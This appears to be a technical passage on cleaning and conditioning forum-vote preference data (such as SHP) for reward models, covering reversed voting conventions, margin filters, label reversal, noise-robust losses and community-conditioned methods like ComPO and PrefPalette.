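The Stanford team's accuracy range of 65–80% for individual subreddits is good evidence that no community's votes are wholly unpredictable, but it doesn't show whether any community's convention is the reverse of the others'. The pooled model was trained on every subreddit, so it could have learned a reversed convention from that community's own pairs and then predicted it correctly. Testing for reversal requires leaving the community out of training.

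Part of the 15-point range is probably due to chance. With 117 test pairs for askcarguys and 164 for askhistorians, the standard errors are about 4 points before accounting for shared posts. Results also depend on the model and data. *PrefPalette* (2025), which predicts votes using attributes of the text, reports 91.6% on r/AskHistorians.

According to the dataset card, a model will do badly on an unrelated subreddit, for example if it is trained on askculinary and tested on askcarguys. The card gives no figure for this. The official test set has too few askcarguys pairs to measure it precisely, but using all 3,503 askcarguys pairs would be enough.

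Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested a similar move, from askengineers to askculinary. They trained language models on the engineering preferences with five different methods and had GPT-5-nano compare the models' answers with the replies Reddit users preferred. Differences between the two subreddits were mostly modest and went in both directions. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B won 54.6% of comparisons on engineering and 61.4% on cooking, so the cooking comparisons may have been easier for it.

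This experiment suggests that training on one practical subreddit doesn't necessarily ruin a model's answers in another. It can't show whether cooks and engineers vote alike, because a language model chose the winners.

### Why Stack Exchange seems to transfer better

Wang and colleagues found almost no difference between sections of Stack Exchange, while the Stanford team expects poor transfer between unrelated subreddits. The main reason is probably that they measured different things. Wang and colleagues tested each section's model on outside benchmarks, not on the other sections' votes. Many benchmark pairs contrast a correct reply with a wrong or irrelevant one, and voters on nearly any question-and-answer site would prefer the correct one. Voters in two sections could agree on all such pairs and still disagree about whether a short answer is better than a thorough one.

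*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) offers some support for this explanation. Askell and colleagues pre-trained preference models on Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then fine-tuned them for other tasks, including summarisation and ethical judgement. All three sources helped, but pre-training worked better when the model only had to tell good text from bad than when it learned to rank one text above another. The advantage averaged 5 percentage points after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and 2 points after 5,000. The researchers suspect that the model has to unlearn a detailed ranking from one source for the next task. A broad sense of quality may therefore transfer well even where finer preferences don't.

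Grouping Stack Exchange sites may also hide differences between them. More than 170 sites were combined into "all other sections", so a site with unusual votes, such as code golf, would have had little influence on the result.

There may also be a real difference between the platforms. Stack Exchange sites share one purpose, similar voting guidance and strict moderation, while subreddits set their own rules and attract people for different reasons. This would help to explain the gap between the Reddit and Stack Exchange models. Training set size can't explain it, because both sets had 800,000 pairs.

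A small training set could explain the Stanford team's warning, though. Askculinary has only 45,710 training pairs, many of them from the same posts. A model with so little data might learn which cooking advice is popular without learning what makes advice good. If accuracy on askcarguys rises steadily as the developer adds cooking pairs, lack of data is the more likely cause. If it levels off well below the local model's accuracy, the two communities probably want different things.

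The small advantage of local models in *VASTU* suggests that Reddit communities agree on much of what they reward. This fits Wang and colleagues' conclusion better than it fits the Stanford warning. Training a model on each of several Stack Exchange sites and testing it on the others' votes would settle more of the question. A model trained on Stack Overflow should do well on the physics site if voters share a general standard. On code golf, where readers reward brevity over clarity, it should score near 50% or below. If it did equally well on both, voting conventions would matter less than the sites' rules suggest.

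## Removing, reversing or reweighting the affected pairs

Once a developer knows which communities or kinds of comparison have labels that contradict the target preference, they can, in rough order of increasing effort, drop the pairs, reverse their labels, give them less weight, train with a loss that tolerates label errors, or have someone judge the pairs again. Many developers would first try a simpler remedy, keeping only pairs with a wide vote margin.

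### Why a wider vote margin doesn't help

A margin filter removes pairs with close scores, where one reader's vote may have decided the label. This reduces random noise, but it keeps the worst labels when a community's voting convention is reversed.

Suppose every voter upvotes one of two replies. In an ordinary community, each vote has a 58% chance of going to the more helpful reply, and in a reversed community it has a 58% chance of going to the less helpful one. If votes are independent, the odds that the winner is the reply each community tends to favour are (0.58 / 0.42)^k for a margin of k votes:

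| Margin | Wrong labels, ordinary community | Wrong labels, reversed community |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 42% | 58% |
| 5 votes | 17% | 83% |
| 10 votes | 4% | 96% |
| 20 votes | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Requiring a margin of ten votes would remove almost all the wrong labels from the first community and leave almost nothing but wrong labels in the second. Herding makes real margins less informative than this, but the filter would still improve the first community's labels and worsen the second's. Margin filters also fail when voters apply different criteria from the ones the labels are meant to capture, because a joke that wins by 400 points to 3 passes almost any margin filter.

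Even for ordinary communities, the evidence on score margins conflicts. The Stanford team trained a model on r/askculinary using only pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score. Accuracy improved on test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5, and there were "no real downsides". But the team also limited each post to five pairs in the same run, so that limit may explain part of the gain.

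Wang and colleagues grouped Stack Exchange pairs by the difference in score and trained a model on each group:

| Benchmark | Difference of 1–2 | 3–5 | 6–10 | 11 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 63.1 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| Objective questions | 59.4 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 60.5 |
| RMB | 73.8 | 76.7 | 76.1 | 74.2 |
| RewardBench | 79.9 | 84.2 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| RM-Bench | 75.2 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 71.1 |

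They conclude that the groups perform similarly. That is fair for the first three rows, but from the narrowest margin to the widest, the RewardBench score rises by 5.3 points and the RM-Bench score falls by 4.1. These could be real effects in opposite directions or chance differences between training runs.

The two results are compatible because the Stanford team measured how well a model predicted votes in the same subreddit, while Wang and colleagues used outside benchmarks. Wide vote margins may make cooks' votes easier to predict without making them a better guide to helpfulness. Neither team isolated a community known to vote in reverse. A modest margin rule is still a reasonable way to reduce random noise, but only after the developer has dealt with the voting convention.

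### Dropping communities by rule

The easiest correction is to exclude every community whose recorded convention conflicts with the target preference. It works best when the convention clearly applies to replies and when other communities cover the same subjects. In the earlier example, where joke communities supplied 5% of the pairs, excluding those communities changes the learned reward difference from 0.16 in favour of jokes to 0.85 against them.

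Losing data may matter less than one would expect. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on samples of different sizes from four preference datasets, none of them from forums. More data often didn't improve scores on RewardBench, and training on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

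Dropping a community does harm when most of its labels are sound. Removing r/asksciencefiction from SHP would eliminate 32,945 pairs and nearly all the dataset's questions about fictional worlds, to correct one kind of comparison. A narrower rule would drop only the pairs that compare an explanation from inside the story with one about the author's choices.

To check the decision to drop a community, the developer can train one model with that community's pairs and one without them, then compare the two models on pairs that people have judged for helpfulness, including some on the community's subject. If the model trained without the community is less accurate on that subject, the dropped pairs contained useful information.

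### Reversing labels

Reversing a community's pairs keeps the data, but it reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half were wrong. If 86% are wrong, reversing them all leaves 14% wrong. If only 30% are wrong, reversal raises the error rate to 70%. Dropping the pairs instead never creates a wrong label.

The best evidence for reversal is the LMArena experiment described earlier, in which Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 labels that favoured complying with toxic requests over refusing them. The reward model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on the other parts, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval, though this doesn't rule out a small loss.

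Movva and colleagues did not use Reddit data, and reversing forum pairs in which a joke won would probably work less well, because a joke may also contain the most useful advice in the thread, while refusing a toxic request is nearly always the right answer to a safety test. They also chose pairs by their content, not by who had voted on them.

No published experiment seems to have reversed forum labels community by community. The closest is *ComPO* (2024), which gives reward models information about the subreddit but does not change the labels. The case for reversing all of a community's labels is therefore based on arithmetic and on results from other kinds of data.

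Before reversing any labels, a developer should look at the 50 pairs that readers judged blind when recording the community's convention. If the readers disagreed with the votes in 35 of them, the estimated error rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 83%, and reversal is justified. Each kind of comparison needs its own check, because in a community that only overrates jokes, reversing every label would mislabel the comparisons between serious replies.

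The test data needs the same correction. If the developer reverses a community's training labels but not its test labels, a successful correction will look like a fall in accuracy. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's chatbot ratings with the reversed labels, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

### Giving pairs less weight

A developer who isn't sure that a community's labels are mostly wrong can multiply their loss by a weight w between 0 and 1. In the joke example, jokes won 1,800 of 2,000 mixed pairs in the joke communities and 900 of 3,000 elsewhere, so the weighted win rate is (1,800w + 900) / (2,000w + 3,000):

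| Weight on the joke communities | Weighted win rate of jokes | Learned reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | +0.16 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 45% | −0.20 |
| 0.25 | 39% | −0.47 |
| 0 | 30% | −0.85 |

A community's estimated reliability, h, gives a starting point for weighting its pairs. For closely matched replies, a weight of 2h − 1 has the same effect as the Crowd-BT model, so a community with a reliability of 0.8 would get a weight of 0.6.

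Down-weighting fails when no other community supplies the comparison. If all the mixed pairs came from the joke communities, jokes would win 90% of them at any weight above zero. With a low weight, the model would need more training to learn that preference, but it would still learn it. In SHP, r/asksciencefiction is probably the only source of its affected comparison. Training at several weights can reveal the problem. If the model's preference on the affected comparison hardly changes until the weight reaches zero, the community is probably the only source.

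Some methods set the weights automatically. *PORT* (2026) describes Dr. DPO, which weights each pair by an estimate of its noise, and wDPO, which limits the influence of outliers. Both are versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. These methods can reduce the effect of isolated errors, but they are less likely to help with a convention that the model can predict from the prompt, because labels that follow it don't look like outliers.

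### Noise-robust losses

A noise-robust loss keeps every pair and changes the training objective to allow for errors. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived one that works for both DPO and reward models:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) L(winner, loser) − ε L(loser, winner)] / (1 − 2ε)

Here L(a, b) = −log σ(r(a) − r(b)) is the ordinary loss for a label that says a beat b, and ε is the share of labels that are wrong. The subtracted term cancels the average effect of the wrong labels. If A is truly preferred to B, the label is right with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε. Averaging over the two cases cancels the L(B, A) terms and leaves L(A, B) multiplied by (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε. The division removes this factor, so the average is exactly the loss on correct labels.

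The proof assumes that every label has the same chance of being flipped, whatever the replies contain, and that this chance is known and below one half. Chowdhury and colleagues tested the loss under those conditions. They took preferences between film reviews, flipped 40% of the labels at random, trained a reward model and used it for reinforcement learning. The resulting language models earned these average rewards from a separate model that served as the true preference:

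| Training of the reward model | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, correct labels | 0.99 |
| Ordinary loss, 40% flipped | 0.78 |
| Label smoothing, 40% flipped | 0.87 |
| Robust loss, 40% flipped | 0.94 |

Label smoothing adds the second term instead of subtracting it, which discourages confident predictions but doesn't remove the bias. If a fraction ε of the labels are flipped, the robust loss needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as much data, or 25 times as much when 40% are flipped.

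A voting convention violates the assumption of equal flip rates, and the robust loss can then increase the resulting error because it treats any majority as a true preference weakened by noise. If A wins a share P of the labels for some kind of pair, a model trained with this loss learns a win probability of (P − ε) / (1 − 2ε). In the joke example, P is 54%. The model learns 55% with ε set to 0.1 and 60% with ε set to 0.3, so the correction strengthens the preference for jokes.

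The method makes more sense with a separate ε for each community. If 86% of a forum's labels are reversed, the developer could flip them all and then set ε to 0.14 for that forum. The method still requires the remaining errors to be unrelated to content. The developer should try several values of ε and check the affected comparisons separately, since overall accuracy may hide a stronger preference for jokes. Training also needs early stopping or a limit on the rewards, because the subtracted term lets the loss fall indefinitely as the model becomes more confident.

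*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proves that under this loss and several others, a flipped label keeps some influence even when the model gives it almost no probability. The paper's alternative, Hölder-DPO, multiplies a label's influence by a power of the probability that the model gives it, so very improbable labels have almost no effect. It can also estimate the share of wrong labels without clean data. But it assumes that fewer than half the labels are wrong and that a correctly trained model would give the wrong ones low probability. If a model has learned from the prompts that one forum prefers jokes, it will give that forum's joke labels fairly high probability.

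### Judging the pairs again

Having people relabel the pairs addresses the problem most directly, but it is slow. At a minute per judgement, three readers would need a combined 19,000 hours or so to relabel all of SHP. They could relabel 2,000 pairs of one suspect type in 100 hours, so relabelling is practical once the earlier checks have narrowed the search.

A language model could relabel the whole dataset cheaply, but it may replace each community's convention with its own. In the VASTU tests, prompted models rejected more than 80% of the comments that communities had rated highly. If the model were biased against short or blunt answers, that bias would affect the labels for every community. A transfer test would then show close agreement between communities because the same model had labelled all their data.

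Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets, none from forums. Some methods used GPT-4o to identify doubtful labels, while others used a majority vote of six public reward models. The researchers then either removed those pairs or reversed their labels, trained Llama 3 8B on the result, and scored its replies with another reward model:

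| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, pairs removed | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, labels reversed | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Six models, pairs removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Six models, labels reversed | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs worked better than reversing their labels in every comparison here, and reversing labels based on GPT-4o's judgement scored lower than no cleaning on all four datasets. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the six models had rejected. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, and some of the labels were correct, so reversing them would make them wrong.

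These scores can't show whether the cleaning reflected a judge's bias, because the final judge was also a model. In a second measure, GPT-4o compared the trained models' replies using the same prompt it had used for cleaning, so a bias against blunt answers would affect both the cleaning and the evaluation. Yeh and Li checked GPT-4o against people on 50 examples and found significant agreement, but only on HH-RLHF.

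For forum data, it is better to ask a language model narrow questions, such as whether a reply is a joke and whether it contains a usable answer, and then apply a written rule to decide the label. People can check these answers more easily than an overall judgment of which reply is better. When an overall judgment is unavoidable, dropping the pairs where several unrelated models disagree with the vote is safer than reversing the labels.

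### Did the cleaning studies test systematic noise?

Most of these studies tested random flips, which reward models already tolerate fairly well. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels at random, their models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. The flips mainly moved predicted probabilities towards 50%. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) also used random flips, at rates of 10% to 40%, in a test with pictures of handwritten digits where the higher digit counted as better.

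*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* introduces SelectiveRM, which compares each label with those of similar replies and leaves out the ones that disagree. On HelpSteer, with 20% of labels flipped, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063, while the best of 15 other methods reached 0.066. But the flips didn't depend on the replies' content. In a community where votes are reversed, similar replies would have similarly wrong labels, so SelectiveRM might discard the few correct ones. According to the paper, the method's assumption may fail when noise resembles a systematic pattern in clean data.

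The same paper reports that Cleanlab, a program for finding label errors, flagged 47.77% of the samples in SHP. SHP's labels can't be wrong at random that often, because no model could then predict held-out votes with more than about 52% accuracy, and the Stanford team's model reaches 72–73%. The flag rate may be so high because the paper scores replies one at a time. If Cleanlab also received only one reply at a time, it had to predict whether that reply had won without the other reply in the pair, and in SHP the same reply can win one pair and lose another. The paper's cleaning experiments don't include SHP.

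*Beyond Binary Preferences* tested one kind of systematic error, a consistent shift in how raters use a scale, and found that it barely affected benchmark scores. But a rater who is always too generous still puts the better reply first, unlike voters who follow a reversed convention.

Two studies found that reversal helped when a reward model trained on the dataset chose which labels to reverse. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), reversing the 20% of pairs with the lowest estimated preference strength improved accuracy on a validation set. *RLTHF* (2025) reports better language models after reversing the 25% of labels in HH-RLHF, and the 20% in TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, that conflicted with its reward model's predictions. Yeh and Li tried a similar method on HH-RLHF, but average reward fell from 6.00 to 5.25. A reward model trained on a forum's votes is unlikely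 to identify the labels affected by a voting convention, because it has learned the convention from those votes.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the test that comes closest to a voting convention. They took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and reversed some labels to favour longer replies (6.56% of the labels) or sycophantic ones (4.17%). To find the reversed labels, they estimated how giving each training pair slightly more weight would change the reward model's loss on a small trusted set, and treated pairs that would raise this loss as suspect.

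The trusted set has to target the bias. To find the length bias, Min and colleagues used 2,629 pairs in which a concise, helpful reply won. They used only 171 pairs to find the sycophancy bias. In both cases their method detected the altered labels better than GPT-4o or standard outlier detectors. For jokes on a forum, the trusted set would consist of pairs in which a helpful serious reply beats an unhelpful joke. The method requires a gradient for every training pair, but the researchers compressed each gradient from 160 MB to 256 KB. The gradients for SHP's training set would then take up about 90 GB instead of 56 TB.

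They also applied the method to the original HH-RLHF labels and had people check 100 of the pairs it flagged, of which 47 had the wrong label. If errors are rare, this is a far higher rate than random selection would find, but reversing all 100 labels would have corrected 47 and spoiled up to 53. Flagged pairs should therefore go to human reviewers or be removed from the dataset.

### A validation set for the corrections

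None of the corrections is safe to use without labels that come from neither voters nor the cleaning method. A few hundred are enough:

1. **Draw the pairs before any cleaning.** For SHP, take 20 pairs from each of the 18 subreddits and 40 more from each of two suspect ones, such as r/asksciencefiction and r/changemyview, for a total of 440. Choose some of the extra pairs because they contain the suspect comparison. Use one pair per post, from pairs rebuilt in both orders, and keep everything else from those posts out of training.
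2. **Have three people judge each pair blind.** Hide the scores and the subreddit's name, shuffle the order of the replies, and ask which one better fits a written definition of the target preference. At a minute per judgement this takes 22 hours.
3. **Never use these pairs for cleaning.** The samples that helped to record conventions, estimate reliability, choose weights or find influential labels can't also serve as the final test.
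4. **Compare models on the same pairs.** Suppose the corrected and uncorrected models disagree on 60 of the 440, and the corrected one is right on 40 of these. That is a gain of 4.5 percentage points, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

The developer should weight the overall figure, because the sample over-represents small and suspect communities. Weighting each subreddit by its share of SHP shows how well the model performs on the dataset as a whole. If the developer knows what users will ask, weights based on those questions are more useful. The developer should also report each suspect comparison separately, since a gain on jokes could hide a loss on practical advice. A developer who tries several corrections should use half of the pairs to choose one and the other half to measure the result they report.

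Perfect accuracy isn't realistic. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators agreed on 73% of comparisons in general instruction tasks. The three readers' agreement rate shows roughly how much accuracy can still improve.

Forum pairs can't show which convention the model will apply to prompts that don't look like forum posts. To test this, the developer can add about 100 pairs of machine-written answers to questions from the intended users, including some that pair a joke with a serious answer, and have the same readers judge them in the same way.

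## Giving the model the community's identity

A developer can keep every vote unchanged and tell the model which forum it came from. A community-conditioned model can then learn that voters favor jokes on one forum but not on another, instead of averaging the two. The developer still has to decide whose standard applies when someone who belongs to neither forum asks a question.

### Names, heads and adapters

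The simplest method is to put the community's name in front of the post. With c for the community and x for the post, the loss becomes

loss = −log σ(r(c, x, winner) − r(c, x, loser))

The community's name helps only if it changes how the model scores the content of replies. A fixed bonus for every reply from r/askbaking would cancel out, because both replies in a pair come from the same community.

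Identifying the community seems to add little by itself. In the VASTU benchmark, Goyal and colleagues gave models the subreddit's name and description along with each comment. AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.61 for GPT-4o and from 0.65 to 0.66 for a fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B. Adding the parent comment raised Gemma's AUROC by another 0.05.

A developer can also give each community its own head, or final layer. A shared network turns the post and reply into a list of numbers, h, and each community has its own weights for them:

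r_c(x, y) = w_c · h(x, y)

If h has 4,096 numbers, each head has 4,096 weights. Two communities with opposite preferences could have weights w and −w, so even a reversed community's pairs would help train the shared network. But a head can only reweight what the shared network already detects.

A low-rank adapter changes the network itself by adding the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, each community requires training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An adapter can learn to detect new qualities, but it usually needs more data than a head does, and small subreddits such as asksocialscience may not have enough.

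*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a compromise for personalising models, in which everyone shares a few reward components but each person weights them individually. A handful of preferences is then enough to estimate a new user's weights. The same approach would suit small communities. One component might reward citing sources and another might reward wit, and a new subreddit would need only its own weight for each.

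### ComPO

*ComPO* puts the subreddit's name in a language model's prompt and uses no separate reward model. Its dataset has 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits in five groups. Subreddits in the same group discuss similar topics but often differ in their values or rules, as r/askaliberal and r/Conservative do. The winner in each pair is always the later reply, as in SHP, and must also have at least twice the loser's score.

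Training has two stages. Llama 2 7B first learns to write the preferred replies, and a frozen copy of the result becomes the reference model. DPO then minimises

loss = −log σ(β log [p(winner | c, x) / p_ref(winner | c, x)] − β log [p(loser | c, x) / p_ref(loser | c, x)])

Here p is the probability the model gives a reply, p_ref is the probability the reference model gives the same reply, and β is 0.1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the winner's probability doubles and the loser's halves, the loss falls to 0.63.

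| | Finance | Science | History | Politics | Gender and sexuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy without the name | 65.7% | 66.1% | 64.1% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| Reward model's accuracy with the name | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.2% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| ComPO's wins against DPO without the name | 56.7% | 55.6% | 62.3% | 59.7% | 55.0% |
| Wins for a random subreddit's name against the right one | 47.8% | 44.2% | 43.8% | 41.2% | 46.1% |

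The first two rows, from a preliminary experiment, measure reward models' agreement with real votes. Giving the reward models the subreddit's name improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The last two rows show GPT-4's predictions of which generated reply would get more upvotes. They suggest that the name had a clearer effect on the language model's replies.

People also predicted which of two replies would get more upvotes, for 239 posts from eight subreddits. They chose ComPO's reply 46.5% of the time and the ordinary DPO model's 37.1%, with the rest ties. Three people judged each post, so their 717 answers aren't independent, and the gap is only about two standard errors after allowing for this. The human results were mixed for history, where GPT-4 had found the largest advantage.

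The subreddit's name should help the model less when the post already reveals the subreddit. The ComPO paper tested this with a classifier that guessed the subreddit from the post, and found the expected relationship, but it was weak. When the probability the classifier gave the right subreddit was ten times lower, ComPO's odds of winning were only about 5.5% higher.

### How PrefPalette works

*PrefPalette*, from Meta and the University of Washington, tries to learn which qualities each community rewards, using 19 attributes. Nine describe style: formality, verbosity, directness, assertiveness, supportiveness, politeness, sarcasm, humour and empathy. The other ten are values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition and stimulation.

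1. **Rewrite real comments.** The researchers took 100 comments from each of 680 subreddits. For each attribute, Llama 3 405B wrote five versions of every comment, from the least to the most supportive, for example, while trying to keep everything else the same. These are the counterfactual data.
2. **Train a predictor for each attribute.** Five versions form ten pairs, so each attribute has 680,000 pairs in which the instructions show which version should have more of it. A small model, Llama 3 1B, learns to score that version higher.
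3. **Weigh the attributes.** Given a real post and reply, each predictor supplies its internal state, h_i, rather than a score. An attention mechanism compares h_i with the main model's state, h, and calculates a relevance e_i. The attribute's weight is α_i = exp(e_i) / Σ exp(e_k), so the 19 weights add up to 1.
4. **Predict the vote.** The model adds the weighted states to its own, giving h + γ Σ α_i h_i, where γ is a learned number. It converts the result into a reward and trains on real votes with the usual pairwise loss.
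5. **Phase out the predictors.** As training proceeds, the model has to work without the attributes more and more often, up to 80% of the time. It can then run without the 19 extra models.

These formulas have no separate input for the community's name. The weights can adapt to a community only through the text, unless the developer trains on each community separately.

The predictors put at least 98% of held-out rewrites in the right order. This shows that they can tell which of Llama's rewrites were meant to be funnier or more formal, which may be easier than recognising humour in real comments.

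### How much of the accuracy comes from timing?

| | GPT-4o | Standard reward model | Reward model with posting times | PrefPalette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/unpopularopinion | 56.4% | 65.9% | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| r/AskOuija | 53.4% | 89.0% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| r/AskHistorians | 66.8% | 89.0% | 90.5% | 91.6% |
| Average of 45 subreddits | 57.9% | 80.9% | 83.7% | 84.9% |
| Later data | – | 56.2% | 68.0% | 69.3% |

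*PrefPalette* reports a 46.6% relative improvement over GPT-4o, which is a difference of 27 percentage points. GPT-4o had no training on these votes, so the standard reward model is a fairer comparison. PrefPalette beats that model by 4.0 points.

Posting times account for 2.8 of those 4.0 points, and PrefPalette's attributes account for the other 1.2. Adding posting times to the standard model raises its accuracy to 83.7%, the same accuracy PrefPalette has when the researchers remove its attributes. Posting times helped Park and colleagues' vote predictor more, adding 7.8 points.

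Even the standard model may benefit from timing, because the pairs only had to differ in votes, and a reply's wording can hint at when someone wrote it.

PrefPalette was trained on r/unpopularopinion's own votes, so its result there doesn't show that it has corrected a reversed convention. Likewise, its 90.6% on r/AskOuija shows that votes in the letter game are predictable, but it doesn't measure helpfulness.

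### Do attention weights show what a community values?

According to PrefPalette's weights, verbosity matters most in r/AskHistorians and sarcasm in r/MaliciousCompliance. Both results are plausible, but attention weights are always positive, so a large weight on sarcasm could mean that voters like or dislike it.

The researchers compared some of the weights with votes in r/AskHistorians. Verbosity and stimulation, which had high weights, correlated with votes at 0.12 and 0.10. Security and power, which had low weights, correlated at −0.04 and −0.06. This is the predicted order, but the two high-weight attributes would rank above the other two by chance one time in six.

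The correlations are also very small. Verbosity has a correlation of 0.12 with votes, so it explains about 1.4% of their variation. The researchers measured verbosity by counting characters, while people rated 100 pairs for each of the other three attributes. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about 0.10, so none of those three correlations is clearly different from zero.

One of the paper's examples adds to the doubt. The text credits a correct prediction in r/confession to empathy and supportiveness, but the attributes listed beside it are stimulation, directness and hedonism. The same three, with identical scores, appear beside another r/confession example that the model got wrong. The scores are probably averages for the community and don't explain either prediction. The regression with a separate effect for each subreddit is a better guide to what a community rewards.

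### Why accuracy falls on later data

PrefPalette learned from votes cast in 2022. Its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 69.3% on data from January 2023, so it kept 55% of its advantage over guessing, compared with 20% for the standard reward model.

Posting times added 2.8 points on the original data and 11.8 points on the later data. The attributes added about the same amount on both. The link the models had learned between posting times and votes therefore carried over to the later data much better than what the standard model had learned from the text.

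Communities seldom change what they value in a few weeks, so the drop probably has other causes. A model may have learned which games, news stories and running jokes were popular in 2022. The scores may also be less reliable, because some recent replies may still have been gaining votes when the researchers collected the data in January 2023. To check, a developer could train a new model on part of the later data and test it on the rest. If it also scored about 70%, the later votes would simply be harder to predict.

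Norms do seem to change over longer periods. Park and colleagues estimated that r/republican and r/democrats both became fonder of humour and supportive comments around the 2020 US election, and that this had faded by 2023. In 2021, some members of r/wallstreetbets left to start r/wallstreetbetsnew because they disliked the original's culture. The new subreddit came to favour supportive comments more and humour less, while the original moved the other way. Adding the year to the label, as in "r/wallstreetbets, 2020", would let a model distinguish the subreddit's norms before the split from those after it.

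*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) modifies DPO so that a preference pair's weight falls exponentially with age. With a discount factor of 0.95 a month, for example, a three-year-old pair counts for 16% as much as a new one. In the paper's experiments with artificial changes in preference, this method clearly beat those that ignore time, and it did no harm when preferences were stable. It can't bring an old dataset such as SHP up to date, though, because it can only favour the newer pairs within the dataset.

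### Can a model work from a description?

If a model could infer a community's preferences from a description, a developer could add new communities without collecting votes from them. Lin and Wei (2026) tested this in *CommunityBench* on 12,149 questions from 6,919 subreddits. GPT-4o wrote a profile of each community from popular posts and comments. Each model read the profile and tried to pick the reply that members preferred from about four options. The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for small communities, which are the most likely to lack enough votes for an adapter.

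Newer models may do better, but part of the difficulty comes from the votes. The paper describes no control for posting time, so some of the "preferred" replies may have received more votes just because they were posted earlier.

In another task, models saw how a community's votes were divided among several replies and had to identify the community. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time, but it kept 92% of that accuracy without seeing the votes. It was mostly recognising topics and wording, so a model that can identify a community may still not know what its members reward.

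*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) uses no preference labels. It learns what kinds of reply a community tends to accept and favours new replies that resemble them. This would avoid reversed labels, but on a joke forum it would still favour jokes, because most of the accepted replies there are jokes.

### Choosing a community for someone who has none

Most questions to an assistant, like the earlier one about wine on a carpet, don't come from any subreddit. *KARMA* (2026) gave a reward model the subreddit and the date and time of posting, which improved its predictions of held-out Reddit votes by about 3–4%. But a language model trained with those rewards performed worse and behaved less consistently. *KARMA* concludes that the extra inputs help predict Reddit votes, but that the model learns nothing from them that carries over to other settings. It added both inputs together, so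 it isn't clear which one made the language model worse.

A developer has three main options: use one reference community for everyone, average over communities, or let users choose. The choice can decide whether jokes beat serious answers. In the earlier invented example, jokes won 90% of mixed pairs in the joke communities and 30% elsewhere:

| Standard applied at use | Reward for the joke minus reward for the serious reply |
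|---|---|
| Ordinary communities only | −0.85 |
| Joke communities only | +2.20 |
| Average weighted by all pairs (5% and 95%) | −0.70 |
| Equal average of the two groups | +0.67 |
| Pooled model, for comparison | +0.16 |

**A fixed reference community** gives every user the same standard, which the developer can test against readers' judgements of helpfulness. But a subreddit's name also indicates a topic, and the training data contains no carpet questions labelled r/askculinary. The developer can check whether this matters by scoring the same replies to 100 everyday questions under the names of several practical subreddits. If the top reply often changes with the name, the topic it indicates may be affecting the scores.

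Averaging the communities' rewards lets the developer set each community's influence. The pooled model favours jokes because the joke communities supply 40% of the mixed pairs. Weighting each community by its share of all pairs reduces the joke communities' influence to 5%, and the serious reply scores higher. With equal weights, the joke scores higher again, because voters in the joke communities are closer to unanimous and so produce a larger difference in reward. A developer who wants equal influence would first have to put the communities' rewards on the same scale.

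**Letting users choose** works best if the options are simple. *EValueSteer* (2025) tested whether models could pick the reply that suited a particular user. The best models were right less than 75% of the time when given the user's full profile of values and style preferences, but more than 99% of the time when given only the relevant preferences. A setting such as "explain simply" or "argue against me" is therefore likely to work better than a long questionnaire or a list of subreddits.

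Assigning each user to one community may not be enough. Lin and Wei treat a person as a mixture of communities. They found that religion was especially useful for predicting survey answers about citizenship, while status mattered more for views on the role of government. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the problem into choosing the context for a request and then judging the replies within it. The same person could then get a joke at a party and a plain answer about a medicine.

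*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns shared reward components and individual weights from people's comparisons, then selects a jury from those people and updates it over time. This requires knowing who made each comparison, which forum votes don't reveal.

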